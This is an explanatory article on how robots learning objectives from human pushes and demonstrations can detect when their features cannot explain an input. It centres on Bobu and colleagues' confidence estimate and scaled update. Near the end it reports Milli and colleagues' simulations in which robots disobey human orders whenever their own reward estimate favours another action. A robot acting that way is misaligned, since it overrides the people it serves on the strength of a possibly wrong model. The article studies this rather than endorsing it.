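# Objective space misspecification: how robots notice corrections that their features cannot explain

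## How a robot learns from a push, and how a missing feature misleads it

Objective space misspecification can arise when a robot learns from people what they want it to do. The robot chooses among the objectives it can represent, and sometimes none of them is close to what the person wants. The robot will usually still learn something from the person's input, but what it learns will be wrong.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a household robot arm that moves too close to a person, who pushes it away. The robot measures its distance to the table but not to people, and the push also happens to bring it closer to the table. It wrongly infers that the person wants it nearer the table, so it moves lower for the rest of the task. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its own objectives explain a push, and learn less from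 the push when none explains it well.

### Features, weights and a noisily rational person

A feature is a number that the robot computes from its motion, such as the height of a cup above the table, the tilt of the cup, or the distance from the robot's hand to a laptop. Adding up a feature over every moment of a trajectory (the whole path from start to goal) gives its total, Φ. Each feature also has a weight, which says how much it counts, and θ stands for the list of weights. The cost of a trajectory is then the weighted sum

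θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

and the robot plans the trajectory with the lowest cost. A positive weight on height makes height expensive, so the robot stays low. A negative weight does the reverse, and with a weight of zero the robot ignores height altogether. Every objective that the robot can represent is some setting of these weights, and the set of all the settings is its hypothesis space.

Designers usually choose the features, and the robot learns the weights from people. This is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. (A reward is the negative of a cost.) The behaviour may be a demonstration, in which the person guides the arm from start to goal, or a correction, in which the person pushes the robot during the task to change how it does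 it. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) states the usual assumption that the expert maximises a reward that is a linear combination of known features. The problem in the opening example comes from assuming that the features are known.

People do not behave optimally, least of all when they are wrestling with a seven-jointed arm. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore developed a probabilistic method for noisy and imperfect data, and a similar model has become standard for pushes. It treats the person as noisily rational: they choose cheaper actions more often, with a probability that falls exponentially with cost. For a push,

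P(push) ∝ exp(−β (θ·Φ + λ‖u‖²)).

Here Φ is evaluated on the trajectory that results from the push, u is the torque the person applies, and λ measures how much they mind the effort. β sets how closely the person's actions follow the cost. If one push has a cost one unit lower than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β is 1, about 20 times as likely when β is 3, and no more likely when β is 0.

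*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers typically fix β in advance. This means deciding how much weight the robot will give every correction before anyone has touched it. In both the 2020 paper and the 2018 paper, the robot instead estimates β from the input. The 2018 paper calls β the rationality coefficient, and the 2020 paper calls it the situational confidence.

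### From a push to new weights

Robots commonly handle a push by giving way and then returning to their old path. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) compares such a robot to a spring. If it was carrying a mug too high, it does so again as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), assume that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong. A push is therefore evidence about the right objective, and the robot can use it while still doing the task.

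There is an awkward gap to cross first. A push is a torque at one instant, while the cost function ranks whole trajectories. Bajcsy and colleagues bridge the gap by guessing at the trajectory the person would have liked. They take the planned path and bend it in the direction of the push:

deformed trajectory = planned trajectory + μA⁻¹U.

U holds the person's torque at the moment of the push and zeros at every other moment. The matrix A determines how the push spreads to neighbouring points on the path, and μ determines how far the path bends. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) explains that without any spreading, only the point the person touched would jump to a new place. With spreading, the path bends smoothly between the same two endpoints.

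The robot then compares the feature totals of the two paths and changes its weights:

new θ = old θ − α (Φ of the deformed trajectory − Φ of the planned trajectory).

If the deformed path has less of some feature, the robot infers that the person wants less of it and raises its weight in the cost function. The step size α controls how much the weight changes. (The 2017 paper writes the rule for rewards, with a plus sign.) The robot then plans again with the new weights and continues.

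The rule follows from the noisily rational model with β left out, which is the same as fixing it at 1. To get a probability, the robot would have to compare the deformed trajectory with every other possible one. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by approximating the cost near the planned path, and they add a bell-shaped prior that holds θ near its earlier value. The most probable θ then minimises θ·ΔΦ + ‖θ − old θ‖²/2α, where ΔΦ is the difference in feature totals. The first term favours weights that give the deformed path a lower cost than the planned one, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The person's effort drops out because its term does not contain θ, so the rule uses the push to bend the path but takes no account of whether the push was a sensible way of getting the result.

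Suppose now that the robot has a single feature, height above the table, with a weight of 0, and that α is 0.5. A person pushes the arm, and the deformed path comes out one unit lower in total height than the planned one. The feature difference is −1, so

new θ = 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

The robot now penalizes height and plans a lower path. This is correct if the person wanted the cup nearer the table. But the person may have been pushing the arm away from their body, and the arm may have dipped because of how their hand met it. The robot makes the same update in either case. In the second case, the person's real cost function is θΦ + wΨ, where Ψ measures closeness to the person. They pushed to reduce Ψ, but the update doesn't include Ψ, so the robot can learn only from the side effect, the change in height. If the next push happens to lift the arm by one unit, the weight on height falls back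 to 0, and the robot has still learned nothing about distance to people.

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues illustrate the same thing with a robot arm whose only feature is distance to the table. When a person pushes the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table, the standard rule brings the feature's weight to its correct value of 1. When the person instead pushes to keep a coffee mug upright, which the robot has no feature for, the weight on distance to the table takes on fictitious values and the arm's path oscillates. The first push is well explained, meaning that some objective in the robot's hypothesis space accounts for it, and the second is poorly explained. Unintended learning is a change in the weights that the person did not mean to cause.

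The 2017 study shows that the standard rule finds the right weight when the robot's objective includes the right feature. Ten people each corrected a JACO2 robot arm on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and steering it around a laptop. In every task, the objective included the feature that the person had to correct. The learning robot needed significantly less force and interaction time than the spring-like robot, and it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood what they wanted, people gave the learning robot an average of 5.1 and the spring-like robot 1.7.

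### One feature at a time

Unintended learning can also occur when the robot has all the features it needs. Someone who pushes an arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the standard rule will then change the weight on tilt as well. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, a 2018 paper by Bajcsy and colleagues, says in its abstract that real users do not isolate exactly what was wrong (reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, 2018). The paper's method therefore assumes that each push concerns a single feature. The robot finds the known feature whose total changed most, on a common scale, and updates only that feature's weight. The person can correct another feature a moment later.

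Losey and colleagues tested this rule against updating every weight at once. They simulated a person who wanted the cup carried lower but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps when it updated all its weights and 3.56 when it updated one. Results with twelve real participants were more mixed. When the weights for table distance and cup angle both started out wrong, updating one at a time brought the robot closer to the right weights. When only the table weight was wrong, updating one at a time kept the cup weight closer to its correct value, but the robot learned the table weight less accurately. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction when it updated one weight at a time.

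So the restriction limits side effects, with some drawback in simple tasks. It doesn't help with a missing feature, because the robot still has to choose a feature from its list and has no option for "none of these". In the opening example, the push concerns distance to the person, but the robot attributes it to whichever known feature changed most. If the robot has only one feature, the two rules are identical. Losey and colleagues explicitly assume that the relevant features are known, provided by the designer or the user.

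### Why uncertainty over the weights does not help

A robot might do better if it kept a probability for every θ instead of settling on one, and acted cautiously while those probabilities were spread out. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) does the first part by combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

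Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so a robot can become confident in one even when none of them explains a push well. A robot might consider three hypotheses, equally likely at first: the person wants the cup low, wants it high, or does not care about its height. If a push has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under each of the others, the robot then gives them probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. If the push instead had probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the robot would end up with exactly the same beliefs, because the rule divides by the total and the common factor cancels. If ten such poorly explained pushes in a row happened to lower the arm in the same way, the robot would become 99.8 per cent sure that the person wants the cup low.

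As Bobu and colleagues point out, these methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. The probabilities over θ must add up to one, whatever the person was trying to communicate.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making robots treat their instructions as uncertain. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a mobile robot. She has dirt paths and grass in mind and forgets about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight across lava. A robot using the paper's method treats the written reward as evidence of what she wanted in the settings she had considered. Those settings contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that does not. The robot plans for the worst case, so it avoids lava. In simulation, this worked even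 without a lava detector, when the robot saw terrain only as a list of fifty raw numbers.

It worked there because some weighting of those fifty numbers could penalise lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that one cannot expect the method to perform well unless the prior assigns some probability to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it. They add that if the robot received terrain as red, green and blue colour values, its hypothesis space would probably contain no such reward. Uncertainty over the weights therefore helps only when some weighting of the features can express what is at stake.

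### What counts as objective space misspecification

In the definition Bobu and colleagues gave in 2020, the person has a true cost function, which may encode any ordering of trajectories and inputs, and the robot has a family of cost functions, one for each θ. The objective space is misspecified when the true cost function lies far outside that family. They give no threshold for "far", and probably could not, since an approximation that is harmless in one kitchen may not be in another.

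Including more features would help in any particular case, and Bobu and colleagues do not object to doing so. But even a richer model is not guaranteed to include everything a person might care about, and a robot that rebuilds its objective space after each new input risks overfitting to the latest one. This applies to learned features as much as to hand-built ones.

Two other failures can leave a robot with the wrong objective even when it has every relevant feature. The designer may write the reward function badly, as when Alice leaves out lava. The robot may also have a wrong model of how people choose, so that it misjudges what they want from what they do.

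Several papers study how reward inference goes wrong when the robot's model of the person is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out mathematically how far a person's behaviour can depart from standard models, such as the Boltzmann model, before the inferred reward goes wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are mistaken about which options the person had. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind earlier methods for learning from corrections: that people intervene only when the robot's objective differs significantly from theirs, that they can tell accurately whether a correction is necessary, and that they trade precision against physical effort. A person who pushes a robot out of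 nervousness violates the first assumption, and adding features would not make that push informative about the task.

A year before the paper on pushes, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) treated the two problems separately in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They analysed how a robot's performance degrades when it has the wrong features, and how it degrades when it misjudges how rational the person is. They also began to study how a robot might detect such errors itself.

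## Measuring how well the robot's features explain an input

To notice that none of its objectives fits, the robot needs a baseline that doesn't depend on any of them. The noisily rational model can provide one by setting its parameter β to 0, which describes a person who acts at random and is equally likely to make any push. If a push is less probable under every objective than under this baseline, the robot has reason to doubt all of its objectives. Bobu and colleagues write on the poster for their 2018 paper that if a person seems to act suboptimally under every hypothesis, the robot probably has the wrong hypothesis space.

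### An idea from pedestrian prediction

The idea comes from work on robots that have to keep out of people's way. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a quadcopter flying through a room in which someone is walking. The quadcopter predicts the person's path by assuming that they are heading more or less straight for a known goal. The person might step around a coffee spill that is missing from the quadcopter's model. They have a good reason for the detour, but under the usual reading of β as a measure of rationality, they have become less rational. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person.

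The quadcopter keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them as the person moves. When β falls, the predicted positions spread out and the quadcopter leaves more room. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which either estimated β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When the quadcopter's model was complete, estimating β did not worsen its performance. In the coffee-spill test, the quadcopter that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than with either fixed value. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

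If the person's goal is also unknown, the quadcopter can keep a joint belief over β and the possible goals. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run this kind of inference on a graphics processor and can update the predictions for one person about 125 times a second.

Bobu and colleagues apply the idea to a robot arm that learns its own objective from people. With a bad model, the arm adopts the wrong objective and acts on it, rather than just making bad predictions as the quadcopter does.

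### Inferring the objective and the confidence together

In the general form of the method, the robot keeps a probability for every pair of θ and β. After each input it updates them all by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × old b(θ, β).

In the earlier example with three hypotheses about the height of a cup, estimating β barely changes what the robot learns from the well-explained push. Suppose there are 100 possible pushes, so that a person acting at random makes each one with a probability of 0.01, and that the robot starts out thinking β is equally likely to be 0 or high. The well-explained push had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 under the three hypotheses. These are all far above 0.01, so the probability that β is 0 drops to 7 per cent. The robot becomes 49 per cent sure that the person wants the cup low, compared with 50 per cent when it did not estimate β.

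The poorly explained push had probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0001, all far below 0.01. The robot is now about 99 per cent sure that β is 0. Its probability that the person wants the cup low stays at about one third, even after ten such pushes in a row, whereas without β those ten pushes made it 99.8 per cent sure that the person wants the cup low.

The model multiplies the cost θ·Φ by β, so doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities. A robot could describe the same person with a weight of 1 and a β of 10, or with a weight of 10 and a β of 1. The value of β would then mean nothing by itself, and the robot could not compare β across objectives. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by allowing only weight vectors of length 1. The direction of θ then represents how the features trade off against one another, and β alone measures how closely the person's behaviour follows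 that trade-off.

### Demonstrations

With a demonstration, the robot can do the full calculation, because it has time to work on it afterwards. Bobu and colleagues assume that the person cares about the resulting trajectory and not about the effort. For a trajectory x, the model becomes

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / sum of exp(−β θ·Φ(x̄)) over all possible trajectories x̄.

The robot can't add up every possible trajectory, so it uses a sample of 1,500. Bobu and colleagues generate the sample by drawing random weight vectors and having a standard motion planner find a good trajectory for each. They acknowledge that they can't justify this method theoretically, but they found that it works well in practice.

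They also reduce θ and β to a grid. The robot in their example moves a cup from a shelf to a table and knows three features: efficiency (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table, and closeness to a laptop. Each feature's weight in θ can be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 27 combinations. Removing the one with three zeros, scaling the rest to length 1 and dropping duplicates leaves 19 weight vectors. For β, they use nine values: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The robot initially treats all 171 pairs of θ and β as equally likely.

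Bobu and colleagues show what the robot concludes from three demonstrations:

- In the first, a computer-generated trajectory keeps the cup as close to the table as possible. The robot puts most of the probability on the correct weight vector, (0, 1, 0), and on the highest β.
- In the second, a real person guides the arm with the same aim. The robot still finds the correct weights, but with a lower β and with the probability more spread out.
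- In the third, a computer-generated trajectory keeps the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot has no feature. The robot spreads the probability almost evenly over all 19 weight vectors and puts most of it on the lowest values of β.

The spread in the third case is even because β is low. When β is 0.01, costs hardly affect the probabilities, so a trajectory is about equally likely under every weight vector and gives almost no evidence for one over another. The trajectory was optimal for its intended objective, but the robot could not represent that objective.

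### A shortcut for corrections

Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to interpret pushes while it is moving, with weights that can take any value. A grid over θ would generally be too slow for this, even with a few features, so the robot first estimates β without reference to θ, then uses that estimate to decide how much to change θ.

The split depends on an assumption about how people push. Bobu and colleagues suppose that the person first decides which feature totals the new trajectory should have, and then looks for an easy push that produces them. The robot can then compare the actual push, u, only with other pushes that would have produced the same totals. All of these have the same θ·Φ, so that term cancels and only effort is left:

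P(u | Φ, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / integral of exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) over all pushes ū with the same Φ.

λ is again the weight on effort. The robot now checks whether the person could have produced the same change in the known features with less effort. If so, they were probably trying to change something else.

To answer it, the robot searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature totals. The integral is still too hard to compute exactly. Bobu and colleagues therefore replace the requirement that the totals be identical with a steep penalty for missing them, and approximate the exponent by a quadratic around u* (a Laplace approximation). This turns the integral into one with a known solution, and the probability becomes

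P(u | Φ, β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. The factor β^(k/2) favours a high β. The exponential favours a low one, and does so more strongly the more effort the person wasted. To find the β that makes the push most probable, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0,

which gives the estimate

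β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues has the same formula without λ. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a later paper that uses this measure, describes β̂ simply as inversely proportional to the difference between the actual and optimal effort.

Suppose that a push has two components, so k is 2, and that λ is 1. Only the second component changes the height of the cup, and height is the robot's only feature. A person pushes almost straight down, with u = (0.2, −1). The smallest push with the same effect on height is u* = (0, −1). The squared lengths are 1.04 and 1, so

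β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25.

Another person pushes mostly sideways, with u = (2, −1). The cup drops just as far and u* is the same, but the squared length of the push is now 5:

β̂ = 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25.

The standard rule would treat these two pushes identically, but their values of β̂ differ by a factor of 100.

The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so β̂ also depends on how hard the person pushes. If the first person had pushed twice as hard in the same direction, with u = (0.4, −2), β̂ would have been 6.25 instead of 25, even though the push was just as well aimed.

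### From a score to a probability

The robot still has to decide what counts as a high or low β̂. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable, E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain the push and 0 if they cannot. (The 2018 paper calls it r, for relevance.) The robot never observes E directly, so it treats β̂ as evidence about E.

This requires knowing which values of β̂ to expect in each case. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct and collected their pushes, so they knew the right value of E for each push. They fitted one chi-squared distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the β̂ values of the well-explained pushes and another to those of the poorly explained ones. During a task, the robot calculates how likely the new β̂ is under each curve and applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. If a β̂ value is 19 times as likely under the first curve as under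 the second, the probability that E is 1 is 0.95.

People often change a second feature by accident, so the robot calculates a separate β̂ and uses a separate pair of curves for each feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) extends this approach for demonstrations by giving every known feature its own β and its own yes-or-no variable. It uses chi-squared distributions to infer whether the person was attending to a feature from how much that feature varies across demonstrations.

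### The scaled update

The robot can now update its weights. It uses one model of the feature change for each value of E. As before, ΔΦ is the change in feature totals. If E is 1, the change reflects what the person wants, and the robot uses the same approximation as the standard rule, exp(−θ·ΔΦ). If E is 0, the change says nothing about θ, and the robot treats it as random noise around the planned trajectory:

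N = (ν/π)^(m/2) × exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²).

Here m is the number of features, and ν is the precision of the noise: the higher it is, the smaller the accidental changes that the robot expects. Combining the two models with the same bell-shaped prior as before gives

new θ = old θ − α × s × ΔΦ,

s = P(E=1) exp(−new θ·ΔΦ) / [P(E=1) exp(−new θ·ΔΦ) + P(E=0) N].

The robot calculated both probabilities of E from β̂. The factor s lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the standard update the robot makes. The new θ appears on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically. The weights no longer need to have length 1, because the robot has already estimated β separately.

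In the earlier height example, the old weight was 0, α was 0.5 and ΔΦ was −1, and the standard rule moved the weight to 0.5. Let ν be 1. Suppose that the straight push, with its β̂ of 25, gets a P(E=1) of 0.95, and that the sideways push, with its β̂ of 0.25, gets 0.05. (The real values would depend on the fitted curves.) N is then about 0.21, and solving the equation gives:

| Push | β̂ | Assumed P(E=1) | s | New weight |
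|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost straight down | 25 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Mostly sideways | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The robot learns nearly as much as before from the straight push but much less from the sideways one. The method slows unintended learning but doesn't eliminate it unless P(E=1) is 0. If the person repeats the sideways push and it again gets a probability of 0.05, the weight rises to about 0.23.

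The standard rule is the special case in which P(E=0) is always 0. The second term in the denominator then disappears, s equals 1, and the robot makes the full update every time. Using the standard rule therefore means assuming that the robot's features can explain every push.

### Setting λ and ν

The designer has to choose two of the numbers in this method, λ and ν. The choice of λ matters little, as long as the designer uses the same λ for fitting the curves and for running the robot. Doubling λ halves every β̂, but it also halves the scores to which Bobu and colleagues fit their curves, so the probability of E stays the same.

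Setting ν too low or too high disables the protection. If ν is close to 0, the robot expects noise of almost any size, so the probability density of any particular change is tiny. If ν is very large, the robot expects almost no noise, so any noticeable change looks too big to be an accident. In both cases N approaches 0 and s approaches 1. In the example, the sideways push moves the weight to 0.11 when ν is 1, but to 0.41 when ν is 0.001 and to 0.50 when ν is 10.

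For the same reason, ν has to suit the size of the changes that people cause by accident, since a value that works for small changes can fail for large ones. Suppose the sideways push had lowered the total height by three units instead of one. With ν still at 1, N would be less than 0.0001 and the robot would make almost the full update, even though it estimated only a 0.05 probability that its features explained the push.

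Bobu and colleagues recommend setting ν with the same labelled pushes that they use for the curves, so that the weights hardly move when E is 0 and move appropriately when E is 1. They list the lack of an automatic way to do this as a limitation. Relying on labelled pushes also means that the robot needs examples of poorly explained pushes before it can recognise new ones reliably.

### What to do when confidence is low

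*Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) describes three ways of using a low β, and the best choice depends on the robot's job. The first is to stop and ask, which the paper suggests for collaborative tasks in which misunderstanding the objective could be critical. The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. A single objective with a high β prevents this, since the robot then has at least one good explanation. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by trying the method on a few simulated trajectories.

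A robot that already knows its task and only adjusts it to suit the person can apply the same test and discard any input that fails. This avoids interrupting the person, but the robot keeps doing whatever they were trying to correct.

The third option is to discount the input, so that the robot learns in proportion to its confidence. A robot with a full joint belief does this by averaging over β and choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost. If it is certain that β is 0, its beliefs about θ do not change and it behaves as if the person had not intervened. The scaled update, a fast approximation of this, is the option that Bobu and colleagues tested with people correcting a robot arm.

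## What the tests with people found, and what a low score cannot tell

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a JACO arm in three experiments, each with 12 people. The first used demonstrations and the second used single pushes, which they recorded and analysed later. In the third experiment only, the robot learned while people were correcting it.

### Four sets of demonstrations

People guided the arm, which carried a cup of coffee, from the upper shelf of a cupboard across a laptop to just above a table. Only the instructions changed, and the robot always had the same three features as in the earlier example: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues computed the robot's belief from single demonstrations and then from all 12 together.

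The first instruction was to keep the coffee away from the laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights, and the other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 still gave the correct weights, but the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The calculation uses one β for everybody, so the two poor demonstrations lowered it for the whole group.

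People then had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. After a single demonstration, the probability was spread over all the weight vectors, at low values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations correctly moved even more of the probability to the lowest values.

The third set repeated this instruction with the person in a different place. Some of the motions that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, which left the robot with low confidence. With all 12 combined, its confidence was fairly low, but it still rated avoiding the laptop as slightly more likely than the other objectives.

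Bobu and colleagues count this as a limitation but call the robot's inferences reasonable, because the robot either finds another feature that can stand in for the missing one or has low confidence. But the substitute works only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, a robot that has learned to avoid laptops may carry the coffee right past the person. Combining the demonstrations helped only because some people happened to take a different route. If all 12 had also kept clear of the laptop, more demonstrations would have made the robot more certain of the wrong objective.

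In the fourth set, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had this feature, but it is awkward to demonstrate. It adds up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the best demonstration lowers the cup straight down and then moves it along just above the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. From a single demonstration, the robot found several weight vectors likely, with none clearly ahead, but from all 12 together it inferred the correct one with a reasonably high β. Merker and colleagues name physical difficulty and cognitive load as reasons people underemphasise a feature in their demonstrations. It's also possible that these people demonstrated exactly what they meant by "close to the table", and that the robot's formula matched it poorly.

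These are four chosen cases, and Bobu and colleagues give no overall error rate. The combined results also come from 12 people, whereas a household robot might get one or two demonstrations from its owner.

### Recorded pushes

In the second experiment, 12 more people pushed the arm once per run while it followed a fixed path without learning. They tried to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. Bobu and colleagues then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. The same push could therefore fit one set of features well and another poorly. This is a good design because the features change while the person's skill stays the same.

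β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Poorly explained pushes scored close to 0. Well-explained ones had a higher average but varied widely, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people pushed. The poorly explained pushes also changed the known features by a non-negligible amount, so the standard rule would have learned from them.

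Neither paper reports how often the robot would judge a single push correctly, and a difference between averages does not show this. The F value gives a rough idea of how much the scores with and without the feature overlap. Dividing 9.91 by 9.91 + 521 gives about 0.02, so whether the robot had the feature accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂ covered by the test. That probably understates how useful the score is, because β̂ becomes enormous when a push wastes almost no effort, and a few such values can account for most of the variation. Some well-explained pushes probably also score low, and the robot will learn too little from them.

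### Learning while people correct the robot

In the third experiment, the robot learned during the task, using either the standard rule or the scaled update. The 12 participants were 18 to 30 years old, ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used the arm before. Each did four cup-carrying tasks with each version, in random order and without knowing how the versions worked. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

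Participants first watched the faulty motion and then the motion they were supposed to teach. They practised once and did two recorded runs, for a total of 192. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference in feature totals between the desired motion and the robot's actual motion. They also measured how far the weights travelled during learning, since a long path suggests that the weights were swinging back and forth.

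| Measure | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Path length of the weights | Shorter with the scaled update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

When the feature was missing, the robot still could not learn what people were asking for. It did better because it made fewer unwanted changes to the rest of its behaviour.

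The results for known features are meant to show that the scaled update does no harm when the robot's features are adequate. The regret result is convincing because a p-value of 0.9991 means that the two averages were almost identical. But the path length result, with a p-value of 0.1584 and 12 participants, does not rule out a modest difference.

Participants also answered a survey on a seven-point scale. They reported less unintended learning with the scaled update, on items such as having to undo their own corrections. Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood their wishes did not differ significantly. Bobu and colleagues report F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046 for unintended learning, but those degrees of freedom imply a p-value of about 0.02. The degrees of freedom may be misprinted, because the other two p-values are also slightly too small for them. The result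 is significant at the 5 per cent level either way.

Two choices made the study easier for the robot than a real home would be. Everyone taught the same prescribed motion, which gave Bobu and colleagues a common standard for measuring errors but meant that nobody was undecided about what they wanted. The calibration curves were also fitted to pushes about table distance and cup angle, the two features that the robot would later lack, as well as distance from the person. The study therefore does not show how the robot would score a push about something its designers had never considered, such as the noise of its motors. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple motion tasks with a few features and do not show how the method degrades.

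### Several causes, one low score

The sideways push in the earlier numerical example got a low β̂, for which there are at least three possible explanations. The person may have wanted the arm further from their body, and the robot had no feature for that distance. They may have wanted the cup lower and pushed clumsily. Or they may have pushed sensibly, but the robot's model of people was wrong. The formula for β̂ assumes that people try to keep the total torque small, but someone sitting down may find it easier to push sideways than straight down. The robot calculates the same β̂ in all three cases. Bobu and colleagues say that their approach cannot distinguish a misspecified hypothesis space from a misspecified Boltzmann model.

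Not knowing the cause hardly matters if the robot only discounts the input, because each of these causes is a reason to learn less from it. It matters much more if the robot tries to fix the problem. A missing feature has to be added, but if the person was clumsy, averaging over several attempts may be enough, as with the table demonstrations. If the model of the person is wrong, repetition won't help, because the person will deviate from the model in the same way each time.

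A robot cannot find the cause from the person's behaviour alone, however long it watches. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this by describing a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function could still fit, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

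Such a planner looks like a cheat, and a preference for simple explanations would normally rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. A planner that ignores the reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. The same goes for a greedy planner paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. There is also an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently plans to get the worst possible result. (These simplicity results are only semi-formal, since they depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring complexity.)

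A robot can still notice a misfit, but to explain it, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and β can reveal a misfit only because the robot assumes the rest of the model is correct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from data, and it takes the second route. An earlier attempt to learn one, by Shah and colleagues in 2019, met significant practical challenges, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

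Milli and colleagues had already proposed a test for missing features that does not need the right value of β. In their simulations, a person gives a robot orders, and the robot disobeys if its estimate of θ favours a different action. A robot with missing features disobeys more than it should, and may do worse than one that always obeys. A robot with extra features obeys more than one with exactly the right features, and still learns to do better than one that always obeys.

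The test relies on some actions never being the best choice, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot has two features and three possible actions, with feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting makes the middle action better than both others. If someone orders it anyway, they may care about something the robot does not measure. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks how many it would have chosen itself, using a maximum-likelihood estimate of θ. If the share is well below one, the robot treats this as a sign that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved the robot's performance when features were missing and did not reduce it when they were all present. The test can still wrongly indicate a missing feature if a careless person often orders actions that are never best.

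### When some objective always fits

The same test shows why misspecification becomes harder to detect as a robot gets more features. Suppose there are ten possible actions with random feature values. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so an order for any of the other eight reveals a problem. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some weighting, so the robot can explain any single order, even one the person picked at random.

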